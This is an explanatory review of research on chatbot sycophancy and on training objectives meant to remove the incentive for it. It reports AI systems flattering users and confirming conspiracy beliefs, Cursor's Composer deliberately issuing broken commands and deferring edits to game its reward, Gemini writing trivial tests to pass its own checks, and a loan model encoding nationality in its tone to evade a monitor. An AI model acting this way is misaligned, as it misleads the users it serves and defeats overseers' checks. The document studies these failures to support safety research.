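People in the sycophantic group felt more understood by their chatbot from the beginning, and the feeling grew faster than in the neutral group, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group on a seven-point scale, a difference that appeared early and lasted all three weeks.

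The other effects were small or absent. Satisfaction with real-life social interactions averaged 5.51 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, felt about as understood by them, and showed no less intellectual humility. They were no more certain of their views either, which again suggests that some of the effects in the *Science* paper are smaller when the comparison is neutral. Three weeks is too short to show whether a small drop in satisfaction eventually leads people to see their friends less.

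People can also like a chatbot without returning to it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants used a companion chatbot and others played word games. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a survey. Only 14 had kept using the chatbot after the study and 6 were still using it, compared with 40 and 26 for the word games. The experiment didn't vary sycophancy, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may get more attached to it than people who are assigned one. But the results suggest caution about treating "I would use this again" as evidence of dependence.

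Two further studies looked at people who already used AI, but did not isolate the effects of sycophancy. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of social chatbots over time and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, which it linked to less contact with other people. The researchers didn't assign anyone to use a chatbot, so people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to one.

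*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers intervened by having participants give up AI for two weeks. Participants were still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. Among the 172 who shared their usage data, AI use was somewhat lower than before the break, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. Participants knew they had given up AI, which could have influenced how lonely they said they felt. The benefit could also have come from spending the time differently, in which case a less flattering chatbot would have left them just as lonely.

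## What deployed systems show

In those experiments, people's reactions had no effect on the chatbots they talked to. Reactions to a commercial chatbot can affect later versions, because the company can train them on users' ratings. OpenAI released a version trained this way in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

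In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for instance for answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes that included fresher data and a different use of memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

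The two posts don't make entirely clear how new the use of clicks was. The first says OpenAI already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models, while the second calls the reward "additional". Neither says how much weight the reward had.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users also tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

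The A/B test was badly suited to catching this problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it serves users better. Users' clicks made the update look good in the test. After the release, OpenAI noticed the problem partly through user feedback and withdrew the update.

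### Several changes at once

OpenAI changed several things at once in this case, and said that each had looked beneficial on its own and may have contributed to the sycophancy. The case therefore doesn't prove that training on user feedback causes sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary reward puts an honest answer 3 points ahead of a flattering one, the thumbs reward cuts that lead by 2 points, and the change to memory cuts it by 1.5. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering one leads by half a point when both are present. Removing either change would fix the problem, so it makes little sense to ask which one caused it. But users would have seen the same behaviour if the thumbs reward had cut the lead by 3.5 points and the memory change had done nothing.

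To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would have to train a version with every combination of the changes (eight versions for three changes) and measure sycophancy in each. The company says it usually tests adjustments independently before combining them, so it may have had some of these versions, but it couldn't tell which were sycophantic without measuring sycophancy. The rollback doesn't distinguish the cases either, because it undid all the changes at once.

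OpenAI singles out user feedback, which it says can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory does so broadly. These judgements are informed by access to the data, but OpenAI published no measurements to support them. The simulations by Williams and colleagues are better evidence that rewards from users can produce harmful flattery. The GPT-4o case shows that a large developer's usual checks can miss it.

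### Engagement in a companion app

A few companies have described training on user signals in enough detail to show what they gained. An early example is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), which describes work on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers wanted users to talk for longer and come back more often.

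The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it dull. A much smaller reward model learned from users' behaviour to predict which replies would keep them engaged. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This method, best-of-N selection with N = 4, did not change the chatbot itself.

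The researchers compared three versions of the reward model with the unassisted chatbot over 30 days. One version predicted whether the user would carry on talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a different one, and the third whether both would happen:

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
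| User carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, selection made conversations up to 70% longer, but the version that lengthened them most did least to bring people back. Asking for another reply is a deliberate complaint, but people may keep talking for many reasons, including trying to get a sensible answer. Two signals that both seem to measure engagement can therefore reward different replies.

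Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were the maximum four stars, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding the top-rated ones. OpenAI similarly writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

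Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. A user who returned every day for a month counts as a success, whether they enjoyed the stories or became dependent on the chatbot. The paper is also rough, with an "X" in place of a few results, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Chai is unusual because its developers published what they optimised. Researchers often study companion apps without knowing what they were optimised for. For example, Zhang and colleagues identified six kinds of harmful behaviour in conversations with the companion app Replika that users had shared on Reddit. Such conversations can document harm, but they don't show whether it came from a reward for engagement, the texts the model learned to imitate or the role the user asked it to play. People are also more likely to post striking conversations than dull ones.

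### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions changed the chatbot's own training. Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were easy to interpret and because users who gave them to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The reward model also predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried them.

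They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from users:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

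Since users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, the 28% gain amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. At the same time, the helpfulness score, given by a reward model trained on annotators' choices, fell by about 16%. This experiment isolates the effect of the user signal much better than the GPT-4o case, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

The models that learned from hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example from the paper, a user says their day is going badly. The original model offers to listen and asks what is on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score reassures the user that tough times are temporary and lists places to get help. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the reward model scores a reply that closes the conversation higher than one that keeps it open. By closing the conversation, the chatbot loses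 the chance to find out whether the user wanted to talk.

Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may be especially open to flattery. The trained models sounded more cheerful, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The paper shows that real users' reactions can change a chatbot's manner and that the chatbot can game those reactions. It doesn't report whether the models agreed with users' mistakes more often or whether people were better off after talking to them, so we can't tell whether the more popular versions were more sycophantic.

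### Coding assistants

A programmer has less reason to want flattery from a code editor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes a system that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Cursor, the company behind the editor, trains the model on which suggestions people accept.

A reward of 1 for each accepted suggestion and 0 otherwise would encourage the model to suggest something all the time, because a bad suggestion would cost it nothing. The three developers' simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the programmer will accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

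0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The negative reward penalizes the model for taking up the programmer's attention, much like the penalty on messages in Benavoli and colleagues' model.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, assuming they worked about as much. Most of the improvement came from making fewer unwanted suggestions, which the model learned to do from user feedback.

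Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), describe training Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. They turn users' responses into rewards and can release a newly trained version every five hours. In an A/B test, the agent's edits were 2.3% more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also responded about 10% faster, which may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages, since adding a one-second delay in Chai shortened conversations by 3%.

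An edit that survives is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has had some time to run the code and find out whether it works. But Composer still found ways to cheat:

- Cursor originally threw out any training example in which the agent issued an invalid command. On tasks it was likely to fail, the agent learned to issue a broken command on purpose, so that the failure never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures.
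- Part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made, so it could not lose anything on code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

The second case looks like deference because the agent left a decision to the user when it could have acted. In the off-switch game, a machine asks because the person knows something it doesn't, but Composer asked because asking carried no penalty, even when the answer didn't help it. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, asked too little. How often a system asks questions is therefore a poor measure of whether it defers for the right reason.

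Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is reasonable for failures that programmers can see, but less so for hidden security flaws. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, programmers accepted nearly half of the wrong programs they checked from the trained model. Both tricks that Cursor describes also left traces in data the company was already watching.

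Systems can still exploit their reward when it doesn't come from users. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in Composer 2.5, a later version, on tasks where automated tests supplied the reward. Such a reward can lead a system to exploit the tests, but it creates no incentive to flatter people.

### Personal conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how often an assistant leads people astray in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified the conversations and summarised common patterns. Mrinank Sharma, the lead author, also led the 2023 study of sycophancy in five assistants.

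The study looked at three ways a conversation might leave someone less in charge of their own life. In *reality distortion*, the person could come away with false beliefs. In *value judgement distortion*, they hand moral judgements to the assistant, and in *action distortion*, they hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values. The classifier rated the potential for each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

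Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, which keeps the overall average low. At the same rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

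These figures describe only potential harm. Someone who asks for a draft of a difficult message and sends it unchanged, for example, may simply have liked it. The researchers also searched for signs of actual harm, such as users acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018%. They think both figures are probably too low, because few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

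In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which Claude agreed with users' false beliefs. Claude rarely invented falsehoods itself. In some severe cases, users described surveillance or conspiracies against them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then built on its answer and asked it to confirm more. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation continued, which Williams and colleagues could not have observed in their one- and two-turn simulations.

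Users often deferred to Claude on decisions and moral judgements. People asked what to text a partner, sent Claude's wording and came back for the next message. Some later wrote that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. In the assistance game, the machine leaves decisions to the person because she knows what she wants. This gives her little protection if she keeps handing the decisions back to the machine.

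The classification is approximate. On a test set, the classifier came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. By that standard, a moderate case rated mild still counts as agreement, yet the headline rates depend on the boundary between mild and moderate. The first screening step also missed about one in ten relevant conversations. The rates may not carry over to other assistants, which have different users and behave differently.

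### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. The pattern was the same across topics, so low ratings for failed code don't fully explain it.

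The ratings differed more when there were signs of actual harm. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, but the share was well below average among users who showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted moral judgements that weren't their own. The method partly explains the second result, because the researchers counted expressions of regret as one of those signs. The contrast still makes sense, since a person who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while a person who believes in a conspiracy thinks the assistant helped to uncover it.

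A reward based on these ratings could therefore discourage advice that people soon regret while encouraging false beliefs that they never discover. Similarly, the owner in the tax-return example gave top ratings to failures she couldn't see.

However, the comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who want reassurance may give high ratings whatever reply they get. A randomised test like Meta's could check this by giving some users a more careful assistant and comparing their ratings with other users'.

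The team also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness shared the users' preference. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over someone's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each and used the reward model to pick among them. Stronger selection barely changed how often the chosen replies did this. This reward model evidently doesn't favour such replies as strongly as users seem to, judging by their clicks, but it doesn't discourage them either. The automated grader was noisy and sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best".

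In the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during the year but stayed below 10%. It rose most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, because it happened over several months and the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. As with GPT-4o, too much changed at once to identify a cause.

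### What people click on and what they say they want

These chatbot studies measured what users did or how they rated the replies, but none also asked users whether they wanted more replies of the same kind. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users the equivalent question about posts. The platform, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

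In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

These are the effects of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological list, in standard deviations (a common measure of how widely answers vary):

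| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Yet participants only slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall, and for political posts they preferred the chronological feed. A company that saw only the engagement data would conclude that users wanted angrier political posts.

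Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly 20 posts collected for each person by how much that person wanted to see them, and picked the top ten. These were happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. But the decline in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping posts by the other side. The new selection contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

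This result weakens the case for trying to cure sycophancy by asking users what they really want. Their considered answers can filter out content that they click on and dislike, but they may sincerely want to hear that they are right. The researchers do find that breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts can avoid much of the problem, though this works because the designers add a goal of their own to what users ask for.

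The study has limits as a guide to chatbots. It covered a single point in time and about 20 posts per person, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already chosen. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The effects on readers may not last. The paper cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking for up to three months had no significant effect on polarisation. Unlike a feed, which only selects posts that other people wrote, a chatbot can write a new answer for each user.

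### What developers say about user feedback

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, try new versions on volunteers first. Sycophancy tests would close the most obvious gap, but a good score offers only limited reassurance. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit 2% of its users did slightly better than the original on standard sycophancy tests.

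OpenAI still calls user feedback "critical to our decisions" and says it is responsible for interpreting that feedback correctly. It did not promise to stop using clicks. Other developers also still use feedback from users. Cursor trains on it throughout the day, and Meta's researchers suggest stricter limits on how much a model can sacrifice other goals to get hearts from users. *CharacterFlywheel* uses such signals only to rank candidate answers. According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback is still central to training assistants, although developers now often add examples generated from written principles.

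Several developers hope to use longer-term signals. OpenAI says it will "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as signals for future use. For coding agents, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as tasks get longer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

Longer-term feedback should help where time reveals the mistake, as when code breaks or a message ruins a friendship. It is less promising for false beliefs, because most of the Claude users who had acted on one still held it when the conversation ended, and they might report being just as satisfied if surveyed a month later. Retention has a similar weakness, since Chai raised it by 30% without measuring whether users were better off.

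## Tests of training objectives meant to remove the incentive

Williams and colleagues filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, and Shapira and colleagues proposed a penalty for agreement, but both remedies leave a system trying to please whoever rates it. If the objective creates the incentive, a different objective should produce different behaviour. Researchers have tested several alternative objectives, mostly on small models and simple tasks.

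### Rating advice after its consequences

Longer-term feedback is slow to collect, and it would be hard to justify giving people bad advice just to find out how they rate it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the consequences instead. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated user acts on it, and a language model called the *world model* predicts what happens next. The rater judges the advice only after these steps.

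In ordinary RLHF, the rater has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that guess. With hindsight feedback, the rater instead sees an outcome predicted by a world model. If the world model isn't given the conversation, the chatbot's words can't make that prediction more optimistic.

The main test was an online shop with three products, such as televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer could not. The customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and bought one product or none after the conversation. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 therefore scored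 0.77.

Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models on 10,000 comparisons each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama played the customer, the rater and the world model. These are the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Training method | When the rater judged | Average rating | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
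| Reinforcement learning | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Straight after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They were still very satisfied with the service. Hindsight removed most of the harm, but the resulting average of 0.18 is only slightly better than the 0 a customer gets by buying nothing. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

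Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of a Llama-3-8B chatbot, trained with DPO on one kind of rating or the other. Participants chose questions from a menu and read answers the chatbot had generated in advance. They rated the service, found out whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
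| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between these chatbots. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o had the same weakness because it relied largely on people's immediate reactions.

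Learning to be honest in the shop made the chatbot only slightly less prone to flattery. On a benchmark that measures how far answers shift with the user's stated preferences, where lower scores are better, Llama-3-8B scored 0.685 before either kind of training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an inaccurate world model does limited harm because the chatbot cannot influence the world model's mistakes. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the small model they were training. The average value after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

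That is encouraging, but a shop is easy to simulate because the outcome can be looked up in a product list, whereas a café's survival has to be forecast. Suppose the café owner follows whatever advice she gets. Using invented numbers, say she rates honest criticism 0.6, praise followed by success 0.95 and praise followed by failure 0.1. If the world model makes the café fail with probability p, praise gets an average rating of 0.95 − 0.85p, which is higher than the rating for criticism whenever p is below about 41%.

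Suppose a café's true chance of failure is 90%. If the world model estimates 60%, it is badly wrong, but training still favours honest criticism. If it estimates 30%, training rewards praise, just as the owner's immediate ratings did. The method therefore tolerates moderate errors but fails when the world model shares the owner's optimism, which a language model that tends to encourage people might well do.

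Liang and colleagues also prove a result about simulations that stop too early. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at each step varies within a range of size D, then the events after step N can change the comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) · D / (1 − γ)

With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this limit is 9 if the simulation stops immediately, about 2.5 if it runs for a year and about 0.7 if it runs for two. But the proof assumes that the rater sees what really happens up to step N, so it doesn't cover a simulation that gets any of those steps wrong.

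Hindsight can also miss a misleading recommendation when the simulation is right. One customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $950 model as the only one that had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, and hindsight would confirm that its racks were adjustable but not reveal the cheaper option. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight* because the rater learns about the chosen product but not the others. In their simulations, ratings closely matched true value when the rater learned about every product. A shop can provide that information, but a café owner who signs one lease can't find out how the other would have gone.

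### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take nearly the opposite approach and keep later consequences out of the reward. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s chooses the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

Under MONA it maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

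where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be. The agent can still take steps that pay off later, but only if the overseer can see why they might.

Suppose an assistant first drafts the checklist by which the café owner will judge a business plan, and then writes the plan. Say the owner gives an easy checklist 0.6 and the plan then scores 0.95, while she gives a thorough checklist 0.7 and the plan then scores only 0.5. These scores are invented. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two scores, so it favours the easy checklist by 1.55 to 1.2. MONA compares only the first-step scores, 0.6 and 0.7, so it favours the thorough one. This works even if the owner doesn't notice the trick, as long as she rates the easy checklist slightly lower.

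One of the experiments was close to this. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and earned reward when it passed those tests. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so a trivial program could pass them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on proper tests the researchers held back. Training with MONA on the same grades produced lower measured reward but better programs, across ten training runs for each method.

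In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to pass the nationality to itself through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern, and then decided accordingly. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, but the MONA model's barely changed.

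MONA therefore removes the incentive for strategies in which an early step leads to reward only later. Making Bob a believer is such a strategy, so MONA would give a recommender no incentive to start it unless the overseer approved.

Flattery is different because it is rewarded within the step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't fix sycophancy in single replies. Their theorem shows that the agent loses any incentive to control later states and rewards, but not the current reward or the overseer's approval, so it can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. In therapy-talk, where the chatbot replied only once, MONA would have made a difference only with a different overseer.

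An agent trained with MONA is also unlikely to learn good moves that look bad to its overseer. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played a famous move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, since developers could still detect and patch most cheating. They meant it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow.

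Farquhar and colleagues also disagree with Liang and colleagues about showing raters the outcome. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the result determined the approval. The model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a warning about hindsight feedback, and would rather rely on foresight and deal with flattery by other means.

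The two results are compatible. In the shop, the outcome that counted was what the customer wanted, so steering towards it was harmless. In the loan task, the outcome measure rewarded decisions based on nationality, so any method that used it would teach the model to discriminate. Hindsight seems better suited to a chatbot that gives advice about checkable facts, and MONA to an agent that can influence how people later judge it.

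### Giving no credit for changing the person

MONA ignores all later consequences except those the overseer foresees. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) had earlier proposed ignoring a narrower set. Its agent plans ahead as usual, but gets no credit for effects that run through a *delicate* part of the world, meaning one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's preferences.

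The designers score an action by calculating the reward that would follow if the action affected everything except the person's preferences, and those preferences developed as they would have after some default action. Counterfactual reward learning is a special case in which the agent's reward function is the part treated this way.

In the paper's small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 and the short way is worth 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person would still be on the path after the push, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way, because it responds to changes it had no reason to cause.

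Designers need to know a lot to apply this to real people:

- They have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, and draw the causal diagram correctly.
- They have to estimate how the person's preferences would have developed by default. They can simulate a trusted policy, write down a rule for how tastes usually change, or freeze the preferences at their starting point.
- They need a simulator or further assumptions. Over more than one time step, experiments alone can't isolate the effect, because a recommendation can change the user's behaviour, which then affects both the reward and the user's later preferences.

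The default also raises again the question of which version of a person should judge. Freezing preferences resembles the initial reward in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, under which Bob, who was already a believer, remained one. Their natural shifts reward, under which Derek became a poet, is closer to simulating a default policy.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the toy recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in users' tastes, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. But even a recommender that picked articles at random changed tastes somewhat, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changed them faster by showing users more of the same type of article. Removing the incentive therefore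 makes a system safe only if the system's side effects are also harmless.

A chatbot would be a harder case than a recommender, because advice works by changing what people believe. If designers treat only the café owner's wishes as delicate, the assistant can still earn a thumbs-up by making her believe her plan is good. If they treat her beliefs as delicate too, the assistant gets no credit for telling her the rent is too high. They would need to separate beliefs she forms for good reasons from those she forms because of flattery, and a causal diagram doesn't show which are which.

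### Learning the goal in Minecraft

One approach, based on the models of deference, is to train a machine to pursue a person's goal, which it has to work out for itself. For years, researchers could solve these problems, called assistance games, only in toy worlds with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled them up to building houses in Minecraft, a video game made of blocks, with more than 10^400 possible goals.

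Only the person sees a blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the person builds. Both can move, place blocks and break blocks. Each correct change adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and lost points. The researchers tried rewarding it only for the blocks it placed itself, which helped slightly. The best PPO assistant contributed 7% of the house. The researchers note that rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks could be dangerous, since it might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks instead.

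In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. This assistant contributed 27%.

The predictions depend on a good model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight simulated builders. Those that built almost perfectly were poor predictors of real people, and produced the worst assistants. The best combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. With a builder of this kind, they compared AssistanceZero with assistants that copied people:

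| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Building actions the simulated person needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the person's next action | 2.3% | 240 |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for the imitating assistant, so it was tested fairly. But they didn't train any assistant with full RLHF, because a rater can't easily judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The experiment therefore shows that an assistance game can produce a better helper than imitation does, but leaves open whether it produces a more honest one than training on ratings.

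Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order was random, and they did not know which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

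The assistant accepted correction, although nobody had trained it to obey. When it built the walls too tall and the person broke a block or two, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Participants said this impressed them, though the paper doesn't report how often it happened. The assistant treated the broken blocks as evidence about the blueprint, as the theory predicts.

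This supports the theory in the easiest case, where the person could see the blueprint and the assistant could not, so a correction was nearly always worth following. The experiment had no off switch, and the assistant couldn't ask questions in words. It also didn't test the situations that make deference fail in the off-switch game, such as an assistant that is confident and wrong, or a person who makes many mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues could score the assistant on the true goal because they had the blueprint, but there is no such blueprint for what a café owner wants.

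For chatbots, they suggest writing down many tasks, having one language model play a person with a given task, and having another judge whether the conversation accomplished it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person without completing the task would still score badly, as long as the judge was hard to fool. They have not built this system.

### Replacing people with AI judges

Developers already use AI judges in place of human raters. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model compares answers according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. This is cheap, and the language model has no personal stake in the answers. But it was trained on human writing, and often on human ratings too, so it could have learned the same preference for agreement.

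Liang and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence on this, because the training they call RLHF used no human ratings. The large Llama played a customer and chose the shop with the more satisfactory service, and training on those choices produced the chatbot that sold most customers the wrong product. The researchers also ran a small check in which people compared shops in ten scenarios, with 30 people for each, and the majority agreed with Llama every time.

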